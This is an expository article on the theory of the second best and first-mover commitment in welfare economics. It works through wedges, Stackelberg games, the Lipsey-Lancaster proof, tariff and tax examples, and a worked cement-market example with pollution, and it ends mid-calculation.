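# The Theory of the Second Best and First-Mover Commitment: Judging When One Actor's Commitment Raises Welfare

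## First best, distortion and commitment: the ideas needed

The theory of the second best belongs to welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares outcomes by how well off they leave people. It deals with economies in which some obstacle rules out the most efficient state. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved its central result, that meeting the remaining conditions for efficiency in such an economy does not necessarily make things better. First-mover commitment comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An actor commits when it makes a choice that it cannot easily reverse and that the others see before they choose.

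Letting one actor commit first can raise total welfare only if the market is not already fully efficient, since no change improves on the best outcome. Many markets are inefficient. Rangan (2026), in *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects*, studies a district where each new home makes the area more attractive, but too little housing is built because builders cannot charge existing residents for that benefit. In Rangan's model, a large developer who commits to building before the small ones decide can leave the district better off, even though the developer seeks only profit.

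### Welfare and the first best

Welfare means total surplus, which is what buyers would pay for the goods produced, minus the cost of producing them and any harm to third parties, plus any benefit to third parties. CORE Econ's *Supply and demand*, a unit of an introductory textbook, illustrates this with a city's bread market. Each buyer has a maximum price they would pay for a loaf, and each loaf has a marginal cost, the cost of baking one more. When bread sells at €2, a buyer who would have paid €3.25 gains €1.25, and the baker of the 1,000th loaf, which costs €1.11 to bake, gains €0.89. Total surplus is the sum of all such gains.

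The price itself drops out of that sum, because the €2 only moves from the buyer to the baker. A higher price shifts surplus from one to the other and changes the total only if it changes how many loaves the bakeries bake. In symbols, for an output Q,

W(Q) = B(Q) − C(Q) − E(Q),

where B is the most that buyers would pay for Q units, C the cost of producing them and E the net harm to outsiders. Rangan writes welfare in the housing market the same way, as the area under the demand curve minus construction costs, with no price in it.

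The first best is the allocation with the highest welfare that resources and technology allow. In the bread market it is 5,000 loaves. Below 5,000, some buyer without bread would pay more than another loaf costs to make, and above it, each extra loaf costs more than any remaining buyer would pay. At 5,000, price and marginal cost are both €2. The market reaches this output unaided only under conditions that CORE Econ calls stringent. There must be many buyers and sellers of identical goods, all taking the price as given. Trade must have no external effects, meaning costs or benefits to others that the person acting ignores. Contracts must be complete, meaning that they cover everything either side cares about and courts can enforce them at almost no cost.

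Adding up euros without asking who receives them is a debatable choice, which Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011) make openly in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*. For a cement plant, they add the gains of its owners, workers, customers and the tax office, then subtract the losses of the neighbours who live with its pollution. If the result is positive, the plant passes, even though the neighbours are worse off. They argue that this is justified because the gainers could compensate the losers, though the test does not require them to. So a change can raise welfare by this measure and still be unfair. Someone who thinks a euro matters more to a poor household than to a rich one will want to look at how the gains and losses are distributed as well as the total.

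### Distortions and wedges

A distortion is anything that keeps a market from the first best. Jenkins and colleagues list taxes, subsidies, quotas, monopoly markups, pollution and congestion among the common ones. The wedge measures how far a distortion has moved an activity from the first best, where the wedge is zero. It equals the activity's marginal social benefit minus its marginal social cost, where "social" means counting everyone, including people outside the transaction.

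Suppose the bakeries formed a cartel and held output to 3,000 loaves. On CORE Econ's curves, the next buyer would pay about €2.98 for a loaf that would cost about €1.46 to bake. The wedge is €1.52, so one more loaf would add about that much to welfare. The wedge shrinks as output grows and reaches zero at 5,000 loaves. Over the 2,000 missing loaves, the welfare loss adds up to roughly €1,500. A sales tax also creates a wedge. Jenkins and colleagues use figures of $90 for a good's marginal cost and 15 per cent for the tax. Buyers stop buying once another unit is worth less to them than $103.50, which leaves a wedge of $13.50.

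Pollution can make the wedge negative. If baking each loaf did €0.50 of smoke damage to the neighbours, the 5,000th loaf would be worth €2 but cost society €2.50. The wedge would be minus €0.50, and the market would bake too much bread. For small changes in a single market, a first mover therefore raises welfare if its commitment increases an activity with a positive wedge or reduces one with a negative wedge, and lowers welfare if it does the opposite.

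### Best replies, and moving first

How far a commitment pushes an activity depends on how others respond to it, and predicting their response takes some game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a game, in more technical words, as a situation in which at least one actor can do its best only by anticipating what others will do. A best reply is the choice that earns a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each choice is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing only their own.

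The numbers in the following table come from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017). We can think of the row player as a workshop that does quick or careful work, and the column player as a customer who places a small or large order. Careful work needs a long set-up that a small order does not justify. Each cell lists the workshop's payoff first.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Quick work | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
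| Careful work | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the customer and the workshop choose at the same time, quick work gives the workshop a higher payoff whatever the customer orders (1 rather than 0 for a small order, 3 rather than 2 for a large one). The customer can work this out, and if the work will be quick, a small order gives the customer 1 rather than 0. Quick work and a small order is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each side gets 1.

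If the workshop chooses first and the customer sees its choice before ordering, this becomes a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. We solve it backwards, starting with the customer's order. A customer who has seen quick work will place a small order. A customer who has seen careful work will place a large one, since that gives a payoff of 1 and a small order gives 0. The workshop therefore gets 1 from quick work and 2 from careful work, so it chooses careful work. The customer gets 1.

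The table is the same, and only what each player knows when choosing has changed. Simultaneous play goes wrong because the customer has no enforceable promise of quality, a gap in the contract that CORE Econ's conditions rule out. The early choice takes the place of that promise.

### Replies that offset and replies that amplify

In many markets, actors choose how much to do, such as how much to produce, how low to price or how many homes to build. The outcome then depends on whether the follower does less or more when the leader does more.

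Actions are strategic substitutes when a follower's best reply to more of the leader's action is to do less. If one of two households sharing a stairwell starts sweeping it every day, the other stops, and the stairs end up only a little cleaner than before. Actions are strategic complements when the best reply is to do more. In a street market, for example, each extra stall draws shoppers and makes a pitch more worthwhile for the next trader. Rangan also treats house-building as a case of strategic complements, with each builder's return rising as others build.

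For firms, *Multimarket Oligopoly* classifies actions by how one firm's more aggressive play, such as a lower price or a higher output, changes a rival's marginal profitability, the extra profit the rival would make from being a bit more aggressive itself. If marginal profitability falls, the actions are strategic substitutes; if it rises, they are strategic complements. Whether the rival is hurt is a separate question. A competitor's extra output and a competitor's price cut both hurt a firm, but it usually responds to extra output by producing less and to a price cut by cutting its own price. So the same wish to get ahead of a rival can lead to quite different total output, depending on what the leader commits to.

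### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a choice that one actor makes before the others choose, that the others see, and that is difficult or impossible for that actor to reverse.

"Earlier" has to do with information more than with the clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One settles its plan months ahead of the other, but if neither knows what the other has decided, the game is the same as if they had chosen at the same moment. That is also why others must see the choice. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, adds that if opponents cannot observe a commitment, a player can claim to have made one and be lying. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window has won,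 provided that the other driver is looking. (Chicken is also a case of strategic substitutes: the more certain it is that one driver will go straight, the stronger the other's reason to swerve.)

The workshop's numbers show why a commitment must be irreversible. Once the large order is in, quick work would pay 3 and careful work only 2, so the workshop would like to switch. A customer who knows that it can switch will order small, and both are back at 1. Osborne (2017), in *Applied game theory*, draws a harsher conclusion for two firms choosing how much to produce. If the leading firm could revise its output after the other had acted, the other would in effect become the first mover, and the supposed leader would earn less than if both had chosen together. The University of Chicago's *Game theory key terms* includes this idea in its definition of commitment, the ability to stick with an action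 that might later be costly. An extra option never hurts someone deciding alone, because he can ignore it, but it can hurt a player when there are several, a point central to the economist Thomas Schelling's account of commitment.

### Does the leader gain, do the followers gain, does welfare rise?

These are separate questions, and a yes to one settles neither of the others.

The leader usually gains, or at least does not lose. Osborne explains why. If the simultaneous game has a Nash equilibrium in which the follower has only one best reply to the leader's action, a leader who moves first can choose that same action. The follower will reply as before, and the leader will get the same payoff. The leader will choose another action only if it gives at least as high a payoff. Games of hiding have no such equilibrium, so the argument does not apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy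 describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer with a gun waits at one of them. If the fugitive commits to a bridge in full view, the pursuer can wait there and shoot.

A leader's commitment can help followers, hurt them or leave them unaffected. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) calls a leader-follower outcome "dominant" when both sides do better than in the Nash equilibrium, and many leader-follower outcomes don't meet that condition. The workshop's customer, for example, gets 1 with or without the commitment. But suppose two people each earn 10 if they both pick one plan, 1 if they both pick another and nothing if they differ. They can get stuck on the poorer plan, since neither gains by switching alone. If one of them visibly moves to the better plan first, both earn 10 instead of 1.

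In Osborne's entry game, the follower loses as much as the leader gains from commitment. The follower is a challenger deciding whether to enter the market of the leader, an established firm. If the challenger enters and the established firm gives way, the challenger gets 2 and the established firm 1. If they fight, both get nothing. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the established firm 2. Once the challenger has entered, the established firm does better by giving way than by fighting, so the challenger enters. But if the established firm has already destroyed its own ability to give way, entry would certainly lead to a fight, so the challenger stays out and the established firm gets 2 instead of 1, while the challenger gets 1 instead of 2.

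If the payoffs are amounts of money, they add up to 3 in both cases, but welfare has probably changed, because the customers, who are not players in this game, now face one seller instead of two. Adding up the players' payoffs gives welfare only if the game leaves nobody else better or worse off. This matters even more in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for a different purpose. Two poachers want to kill a rare antelope and sell the trophy. One would drive the animal towards the other, who has the gun and the truck and could leave with the carcass, so the plan collapses. Then the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off. This makes the promise to share believable, the hunt goes ahead, and both poachers, leader and follower, are better off. But everyone who valued the antelope alive is worse off, so the commitment may well have lowered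 welfare.

To judge whether a particular first mover raises welfare, it helps to take the steps in this order:

1. Find what keeps the market from the first best, and whether anyone could remove it.
2. Work out the sign of the welfare effect: which way the wedge points, in this market and in others that the commitment touches.
3. Work out how followers respond. The answer differs between a few sellers choosing quantities, sellers setting prices or trying to keep rivals out, markets that need a critical mass of participants, and public goods or congested roads, where followers can undo what the leader does.
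4. Check that the commitment is real, and that rivals do not burn up the gains in a fight over who gets to go first.
5. Compare the first mover with other remedies for the same distortion.

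## Finding which efficiency conditions fail, and what follows for the others

Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* that when nobody can remove a distortion, such as a cartel's high price, it can be a mistake to satisfy all the other efficiency conditions. A distortion in one market changes which prices and quantities are best in others, including markets with no distortion of their own. Anyone judging a first mover therefore needs to know which efficiency condition fails and which other markets the failure affects.

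### The theorem

An efficiency condition compares what one more unit of a good is worth with what it costs. Economists measure both in units of another good rather than money. Suppose people would give up two kilos of rice for another loaf of bread, and baking it would use resources that could have produced one kilo. The loaf is worth more than it costs, so the economy should bake more bread and grow less rice. At the first best, the value and cost of one more unit are equal for every good.

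Lipsey and Lancaster considered an economy in which every market affects the others and some obstacle keeps one of the efficiency conditions from holding. They wrote that "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". (Paretian refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An allocation is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing.) The second-best optimum, the best allocation attainable while the obstacle remains, normally departs from all the other conditions.

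We therefore cannot rank two economies by counting the conditions that each one meets. An economy that meets nine out of ten may have lower welfare than one that meets five. Where there are several distortions, removing one of them may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. No general rule gives the direction or size of the best departures from the remaining conditions. If a government has to live with a tax on one good, its best response may include a higher tax on some goods, a lower tax on others and a subsidy on the rest. Making a distortion uniform does not reliably raise welfare either. An economy in which every industry has the same degree of monopoly may do no better than one in which the degree varies.

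### The proof

Suppose an economy produces n goods in quantities x₁, …, xₙ, and welfare is a function F of those quantities. The production constraint Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes the combinations that the economy can just produce with its resources. Fᵢ is the marginal value of good i, the rate at which welfare rises with xᵢ, and Φᵢ is its marginal cost in resources.

Lagrange's method, the standard tool for such problems, gives the constraint a multiplier λ, which is roughly the welfare value of one more unit of resources. We then look for quantities at which no small change would raise F − λΦ. That gives

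Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every good i.

Dividing by the equation for good n, the reference good, removes λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for i = 1, …, n − 1.

These are the efficiency conditions. The left side is the value of good i in units of good n, and the right side is its cost in the same units. Now suppose that a monopolist makes good 1 and always charges k times its marginal cost, relative to good n. Buyers buy until a good's marginal value matches its price, so the monopolist imposes a new constraint:

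F₁/Fₙ = k·Φ₁/Φₙ, with k not equal to 1.

This constraint gets a multiplier of its own, μ, and the expression to maximise becomes

F − λ′Φ − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k·Φ₁/Φₙ).

Setting its derivative with respect to each xᵢ to zero gives

Fᵢ = λ′Φᵢ + μHᵢ,

where Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ².

The new ingredients have two subscripts. F₁ᵢ, for instance, is the rate at which the marginal value of good 1 changes as the quantity of good i rises. Taken together, Hᵢ measures how much one more unit of good i would shift the monopolist's constraint. Dividing by the equation for good n as before, we get

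Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Φᵢ/Φₙ) · [1 + μHᵢ/(λ′Φᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(λ′Φₙ)].

The old condition for good i holds only if the two brackets are equal. They would be equal if μ were zero, but then the equation for good 1 would reduce to F₁/Fₙ = Φ₁/Φₙ, which contradicts the monopolist's constraint. Since μ must be nonzero, the brackets are equal only if Hᵢ/Φᵢ = Hₙ/Φₙ, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that. The 1956 printing mistakenly left Φᵢ and Φₙ out of the brackets, and Wiens (2019) corrects this in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*.

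A planner at the first best can set butter output by looking only at butter's value and cost, because small shifts of resources between other goods neither raise nor lower welfare. That stops being true when another good is stuck at the wrong output. If the city cannot break up the bread cartel that held output to 3,000 loaves when 5,000 were best, it can still sell butter slightly below cost, and people who buy more butter will buy more bread. The first small cut below cost loses almost nothing in the butter market and brings a larger gain in the bread market. Rolls compete with bread, so the city would want them priced slightly above cost.

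A common illustration of the theorem, a recipe with a missing ingredient, makes it look more obvious than it is. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, imagines a cook who has no chocolate for a chocolate cake and does better to buy a cake than to follow the rest of the recipe. Wiens points out that F and Φ are continuous, so a small departure from the ideal makes only a small difference to welfare. The proof covers exactly these cases, where it is very tempting to think that the nearest attainable point to the ideal must be the best one.

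### A duty that stays in place

In the article's main worked example, a small country makes one good, exports part of it and imports two others at fixed world prices. The government cannot change its duty on one of the imports and must choose the duty on the other. It hands all the revenue back to consumers, so the duties matter only because they change relative prices.

Let X be the home good, cheese, and Z the import with the fixed duty, wine. Y is the other import. Let p and q be the world prices of Y and Z in units of cheese, and t and s the two duty rates. Consumers buy each import until one more unit is worth its price including duty. A small change in what they consume therefore changes welfare, in units of cheese, by

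dW = dX + (1 + t)p·dY + (1 + s)q·dZ.

The country pays for its imports with cheese, so X + pY + qZ stays constant and dX = −p·dY − q·dZ. Substituting,

dW = t·p·dY + s·q·dZ.

The change in each import counts in proportion to its wedge, which here is the duty per unit.

Suppose Y starts with no duty. The first term is then zero, so a small duty on Y raises welfare exactly when it increases imports of wine. If Y starts with the same duty rate as wine, the formula becomes dW = −s·dX, and a further increase in Y's duty raises welfare exactly when it makes people eat less cheese. The answer therefore depends on which goods go together, as Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, sets out:

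- If Y complements the home good, as crackers complement cheese, the best duty on Y is higher than the duty on wine. Dearer crackers mean that people eat less cheese, of which they eat too much.
- If Y is a substitute for both other goods, as olives might be, the best duty lies between zero and the duty on wine.
- If Y complements the taxed import, as wine glasses do, the best duty is negative. Wine imports are already too low, and a subsidy on glasses raises them.

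Lipsey also gives a formula for consumers who divide their spending equally among the three goods. The table applies it to a country that makes 120 units of cheese, can buy a unit of either import abroad for one unit of cheese, and charges a 50 per cent duty on wine.

| Duty on olives | Cheese eaten | Olives | Wine | Welfare loss compared with no duties, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
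| 0% | 45 | 45 | 30 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 48 | 40 | 32 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 51.4 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 1.9% |

With no duties, people would consume 40 of each. Leaving olives free of duty meets the one condition that the government can meet, but welfare is highest with a 20 per cent duty. The example also applies to customs unions, in which members drop duties on one another's goods but keep them on everyone else's. If both duties start at 50 per cent, abolishing the duty on olives through a union with the olive growers brings a small gain, and cutting it to 20 per cent brings a larger one. Lipsey and Lancaster concluded that, for substitutes like these, a partial cut is more likely to raise welfare than a complete one.

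The same algebra applies to taxation. Governments cannot tax leisure directly, so leisure takes the place of the untaxed home good, and goods that people use in their free time should bear higher taxes than goods that compete with free time. Lipsey and Lancaster imagined two people and two goods. The first person uses one good in his free time, while the other good replaces his free time. For the second person, the goods' roles are reversed. The best taxes then make the two people pay different prices for the same goods. Switching to uniform prices while raising the same revenue restores a textbook efficiency condition, that all buyers should face the same prices, but makes both people worse off.

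### A regulated firm beside a monopoly

Their other example has three industries that use only labour, at constant cost. One is competitive. Another is a monopoly that charges k times its marginal cost relative to the competitive industry, and nobody can stop it. The state runs the third and wants to price its product in the public interest.

Suppose that it prices at marginal cost, as the first-best rule demands. Output is then right in relation to the competitive industry but too high in relation to the monopoly, which makes too little. If it copies the monopoly's markup, it puts the comparison with the monopoly right but makes too little in relation to the competitive industry. When spending shares are constant, the best price lies in between. Relative to the competitive industry, the price should be

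k(α + γ)/(α + kγ)

times marginal cost, where α is the share of spending that goes to the monopoly and γ the share that goes to the competitive industry. If those shares are equal and the monopoly charges twice its cost, the regulated firm should charge four-thirds of its own. The larger the monopoly's share, the closer the regulated firm should come to its markup.

Whether the regulated price should be above or below cost depends on consumers' tastes. Lipsey and Lancaster asked what a planner could conclude from knowing only whether each pair of goods were substitutes or complements. Only one of the eight combinations they examined settled the question. For the others, the planner also needs to know how strong the cross-effects are, which is much harder to find out.

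### Where the theorem came from

The idea predates the proof. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* finds it in Pareto's writing on free trade and protection early in the twentieth century, and again in Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Joseph Stiglitz's *In Praise of Frank Ramsey* (2015) credits the philosopher and mathematician Ramsey with the first successful exercise of the kind, his analysis of taxes in the 1920s. In 1950, Jacob Viner showed that a customs union can divert trade from a cheap supplier outside the union to a more expensive one inside it, so removing some tariffs can make world production less efficient. James Meade worked through many such cases in *Trade and Welfare* (1955), from which Lipsey and Lancaster took the term "second best".

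Accounts of what happened next differ. Lipsey remembers reading an article on customs unions one morning at the London School of Economics and realizing that several economists had been rediscovering the same theorem. He told Lancaster, who wrote a proof that afternoon and sent it to a journal. Gradoz compares this with Lancaster's account, in which the two men had the idea simultaneously and wrote separate papers without knowing it, until the economist Harry Johnson, a member of the journal's editorial board, suggested that they combine them. Gradoz also found a 1972 letter in which Johnson accused Lancaster of rushing to secure priority. Johnson wrote that the idea was Lipsey's, then claimed it for himself. All agree that the paper was written in a hurry, and its mathematics contained enough mistakes that Lipsey and Lancaster both later reprinted a corrected 1973 version.

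### When the old rules survive

The theorem holds only "in general", and its proof shows fairly clearly where to look for exceptions. Hᵢ consists of cross-effects between goods. If the marginal value and marginal cost of each good depend only on its own quantity (additive separability), then Hᵢ is zero for every good except good 1 and the reference good, and the old rule Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Φᵢ/Φⱼ holds between any two of the others.

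Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston raised separability as an objection in 1965, and in 1967 they looked for conditions under which policymakers can deal with one part of an economy without considering the rest. Lipsey accepts that if two parts of the economy don't affect each other, a fault in one is no reason to change the other. But he knows of few, if any, cases in which anyone has shown that real markets are separable. Wiens, drawing on later proofs, likewise considers full agreement between the first-best and second-best conditions a special case that would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

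Even when tastes are separable, only some of the rules still hold. The consumers in the table have separable tastes, but the best duty on olives was still 20 per cent, because the wine duty distorts the price of wine relative to cheese, and we measure the price of olives against cheese. If the country also imported figs, the best duties on olives and figs would be equal, so the choice between them would stay undistorted. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has defended a related exception for ideals in general. He finds it plausible that the best achievable outcome is the one closest to the ideal if an outcome's value comes from separate goods and more of each is always better.

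The form of the obstacle also matters. Wiens argues that political theorists are wrong to think that any constraint makes the theorem's warning apply. Suppose the country caps wine imports at 30 units instead of taxing wine. No duty on olives can now change the quantity of wine, so dZ = 0 and the formula reduces to dW = t·p·dY. The best duty on olives is zero, and people consume 45 units each of olives and cheese. Under the 50 per cent duty on wine, a zero rate on olives led to exactly the same consumption but was a mistake. A fixed markup or tax rate leaves the distorted quantity free to move, so it is worth adjusting other prices to move it.

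### Can there be rules for piecemeal policy?

Few economists would try to calculate the second-best optimum of an entire economy. They want a rule for piecemeal policy, which corrects one distortion while others remain. Arnold Harberger, a co-author of the cement-plant test described earlier, gave the most practical answer in 1971. He defined one set of activities with significant distortions and another of activities that a given policy would noticeably change. Only activities in both sets matter, because the welfare effect of a small change in an activity is its wedge multiplied by the change in its quantity, which is zero if either is zero. Harberger thought the overlap would usually be small enough for economists to handle.

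Lipsey doubts Harberger's estimate of how many markets matter. He puts the share of activities with distortions at close to 100 per cent, since most firms set their own prices, most products differ from their rivals', governments intervene almost everywhere, and nearly everyone makes decisions with incomplete information. He also knows of no evidence that a typical policy changes only a few activities. These are fair objections to Harberger's estimate, but they don't undermine his method, which requires the same case-by-case evidence on which quantities change that Lipsey asks for. A commitment by one firm will probably change fewer quantities than a new national tax.

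Other economists have looked for rules that need less information, such as lowering the highest tax first. In the tariff example, this raises welfare if the highest duty is on an import that competes with cheese, the home good. But if it is on crackers, which people eat with cheese, the last part of a cut down to the rate on wine lowers welfare. In 1986 Tatsuo Hatta proved a more careful version, in which lowering the highest tax and raising the lowest increases welfare if tax receipts rise in both markets and both goods are substitutes for all other goods taken together. Lipsey objects that the theorem covers only tax distortions. Nobody knows whether it holds when the same economy also has monopolies, pollution and missing markets. He also faults all such rules for ignoring technology. For example, two competing firms with small markups may look better under these rules than one firm with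 a large markup, even though the large markup may pay for research that later lowers everyone's costs.

Some of the rules hold up better than Lipsey's paper suggests. He correctly argues that the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one fails at high enough tax rates. But under his own formula for equal spending shares, a single duty is better than two duties of half the size only when the smaller duties are above roughly 800 per cent.

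### Ng's argument from ignorance

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended the first-best rule in a different way in 1977. Suppose we know a distortion exists somewhere but have no idea whether the price in the market we control should be higher or lower because of it. Ng called policy under such ignorance "third best" and concluded that we should follow the first-best rule as if there were no distortion.

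The argument depends on the loss growing faster and faster as the price moves away from the best one. Suppose the best price for rolls is equally likely to be 10 cents above cost or 10 cents below it. Let the loss be 1 if we miss by 10 cents and 4 if we miss by 20. Pricing at cost loses 1 for certain. Pricing 10 cents above cost loses nothing if the guess is right and 4 if it is wrong, an average of 2. When we do not know which way to move, a wrong move adds more loss than a right one removes, so it is better to leave the price at cost.

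Lipsey replies that damage need not grow this way. In the tariff example, no finite duty can reduce welfare to zero, so the curve of welfare against the duty must eventually flatten, and once it does, a gamble can raise expected welfare. But with equal spending shares and no duty on wine, his formula puts the turning point at a duty on olives of about 106 per cent, and a duty on wine pushes it higher. Ng's assumption therefore looks reasonable in this example for the moderate departures that most policy involves. His other assumption is more vulnerable, because people who set prices are seldom entirely ignorant of the direction. Anyone who has watched shoppers choose between bread and rolls knows which way a bread cartel should move the price of rolls, and with that knowledge the argument for pricing rolls at cost no longer holds.

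Ng commented on these criticisms, and Lipsey answered in 2017 with *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, which contrasts the static view of an economy with an evolutionary one. Lipsey had prepared for this contrast ten years earlier by arguing that firms that invest in research cannot attach probabilities to the results, so we do not know which allocation was best until afterwards. If so, a first-best rule for anything that affects innovation has no well-defined target, and Ng's default has no basis there, though it still has one for matters such as the price of bread.

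### Does the theory justify any intervention?

Critics have often complained that if no general rule holds, a government can apparently defend almost any tariff or subsidy by pointing to a distortion somewhere else. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, goes further and dismisses the theory as a feature of one blackboard model, with nothing to contribute to public questions.

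Lipsey gives two answers. One is that first-best theory can be used to support bad advice just as easily. Advisers have told poor countries to abolish "distorting" sugar subsidies, after which subsidised American sugar wiped out the local industry and its workers stayed unemployed. The other is that markets coordinate activity better than any known alternative, and that the case for them never rested on proofs of perfect efficiency. Anyone who proposes to depart from competition therefore has to give good reasons. Lipsey thinks this burden of proof rules out the massive tariffs many developing countries used to have, but leaves room for a carefully designed temporary tariff to protect a new industry. He applies the same presumption to private restraints on competition.

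The second answer is stronger than the first, since one set of bad advice does not excuse another. It also suits the case of a first mover, whose supporters should be able to name the distortion the first mover offsets and explain how. Research since then has mostly kept the theorem and examined the obstacles more closely. Robin Boadway's survey *Second‐Best Theory* (2017) describes work that derives distortions from limits on the policies open to governments, or from features of the economy, instead of assuming them. Outside economics, Wiens applies the theorem to trade-offs between ideals such as freedom, equality and security, and *The Epistemology of Second Best* applies it to knowledge, arguing that more knowledge does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

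### Which distortions to count

Judging one commitment is easier than designing the best policy for an economy, because we only have to compare the world with and without the commitment. Lipsey thinks economists can do useful work on questions of this size, and gives the example of Ontario Hydro, an electricity company that for years charged the average cost of its cheap hydroelectric, medium-cost nuclear and expensive coal power. Whenever demand exceeded supply at that price, it built another plant, although its customers would not have paid what the new electricity cost. Economists can identify that gap between price and cost without a model of the Canadian economy.

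For a first mover, a workable rule is to count a distortion if the commitment would noticeably change the quantity of the distorted activity, and if the wedge times that change is not trivial next to the main effect. The search can start with the leader's own product and those of its rivals, then move on to close substitutes and complements, the main inputs, and costs or benefits to outsiders. Suppose that one member of the bread cartel commits to baking more. At 3,000 loaves, each extra loaf adds about €1.52 to welfare in the bread market itself. Other markets compare as follows, with invented figures:

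| Activity | Wedge | Change per extra loaf | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke from the ovens | −€0.50 a loaf | One loaf's smoke | Yes: −€0.50 |
| Rolls from another cartel | €1 a roll | 0.3 fewer rolls | Yes: −€0.30 |
| Butter, with a 15% sales tax | €0.15 per euro of cost | €0.20 more butter | No: only €0.03 |
| Rice, competitive and untaxed | None | Less rice | No |
| Phone calls from a monopoly | Large | None | No |

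Counting the smoke and the rolls cuts the gain from an extra loaf from €1.52 to €0.72. The phone monopoly has no bearing on the decision about bread, even though it may be the worst distortion in the city. The same is true of any market in which a quota fixes the quantity, however large its wedge, unless the commitment would make the quota stop binding.

When a market clearly has a wedge but we cannot tell whether the commitment would increase or reduce the activity, Ng's reasoning suggests entering zero as the best guess and noting that it could be wrong in either direction. If the commitment would reduce the profits that pay for research, the effect on future costs belongs on the list even though nobody can estimate it reliably, because, as Lipsey points out, a small change in the growth rate can eventually outweigh everything else in the table.

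## Working out the sign of the welfare effect

The smoke, the rolls and the butter each entered the sum for the bread cartel as a wedge multiplied by a change in quantity. Doing the same sum for everything that a commitment changes gives the sign of its welfare effect.

### The formula

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the quantities of all the activities in an economy, and W the welfare they produce together. If activity i changes by a small amount dxᵢ, welfare changes by its wedge wᵢ times dxᵢ, and if several activities change at once, we add up the effects:

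dW = w₁dx₁ + w₂dx₂ + … + wₙdxₙ.

Kleven (2020), in *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, explains why such a short formula can be enough. People already choose what suits them best, so a small change in their behavior leaves them about as well off as before, and only its effect on everyone else matters. In the simplest case, where taxes are the only distortion, the efficiency effect of a small reform equals the change in tax revenue that results from people's changed behavior.

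Now suppose that a leader chooses its activity x_L first and each follower j replies. Let rⱼ be the number of units by which follower j's activity changes when the leader adds one, once the followers have also adjusted to each other. Then dxⱼ = rⱼdx_L, and dividing by dx_L gives

dW/dx_L = w_L + r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … for all the followers.

At the first best, every wedge is zero, so the expression is zero regardless of how the followers respond. A small commitment therefore has no first-order effect on welfare, and a large one lowers it.

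When there are wedges, the sign of the welfare effect depends on more than the leader's own wedge. Suppose one more unit from the leader is worth €2 more than it costs but displaces a follower's unit that was worth €3 more than it cost. Welfare then falls by €1, although the leader's extra unit looks like an improvement on its own.

### Withholding output in a polluting market

Two equal groups of plants make cement. Buyers will take Q tonnes at a price of P = 100 − Q euros, and in each group the marginal cost of the xth tonne is x euros. If every plant takes the price as given, each group produces until its marginal cost equals the price, so x = P = 100 − 2x. This gives 33.3 tonnes per group and Q = 66.7. Welfare is the most buyers would pay for that output, 100Q − Q²/2, minus each group's cost of x²/2, which comes to €3,333.

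Now one owner takes over the first group and commits to its output x_L before the others decide. The second group stays a fringe, which means that its plants are so small that each takes the price as given. The fringe produces until its marginal cost equals the price:

x_F = 100 − x_L − x_F, so x_F = 50 − x_L/2.

For each tonne the leader withholds, the fringe adds half a tonne, so r = −½. The price is 50 − x_L/2, so the leader's profit is x_L(50 − x_L/2) − x_L²/2 = 50x_L − x_L², which is highest at x_L = 25. The fringe then makes 37.5 tonnes, the price rises to €37.50 and welfare falls to €3,281.

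Welfare falls by €52. Buyers get 4.2 tonnes less cement, which would lower welfare by only €13 if the leader and the fringe split the remaining output equally. The other €39 is lost because they split it unequally, so the fringe makes its last tonne for €37.50 when the leader could have made another for €25.

Suppose next that each tonne from either group does e euros of harm to people living nearby. The leader's wedge becomes the price minus its marginal cost minus e, or 50 − 1.5x_L − e. The fringe's price still equals its marginal cost, so its wedge is −e. The formula gives

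dW/dx_L = (50 − 1.5x_L − e) + (−½)(−e) = 50 − 1.5x_L − e/2.

At the starting point of 33.3 tonnes this equals −e/2, so the first tonnes the leader withholds raise welfare by about e/2 each. Each tonne withheld spares the neighbours e, but the fringe produces half a tonne more, which harms them by e/2. Over the 8.33 tonnes the leader withholds, the gain is 4.17e. The cost is the same €52 as before, so the commitment raises welfare if e is more than €12.50.

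| Harm per tonne (e) | Welfare, all plants taking the price as given | Welfare with the leader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 3,333 | 3,281 | −52 |
| €5 | 3,000 | 2,969 | −31 |
| €12.50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| €25 | 1,667 | 1,719 | +52 |

The leader behaves identically in every row. It cares about profit, and the harm falls on others.

### Small gains in proportion, large costs by the square

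If the leader withholds h tonnes, welfare changes by

(e/2)h − ¾h².

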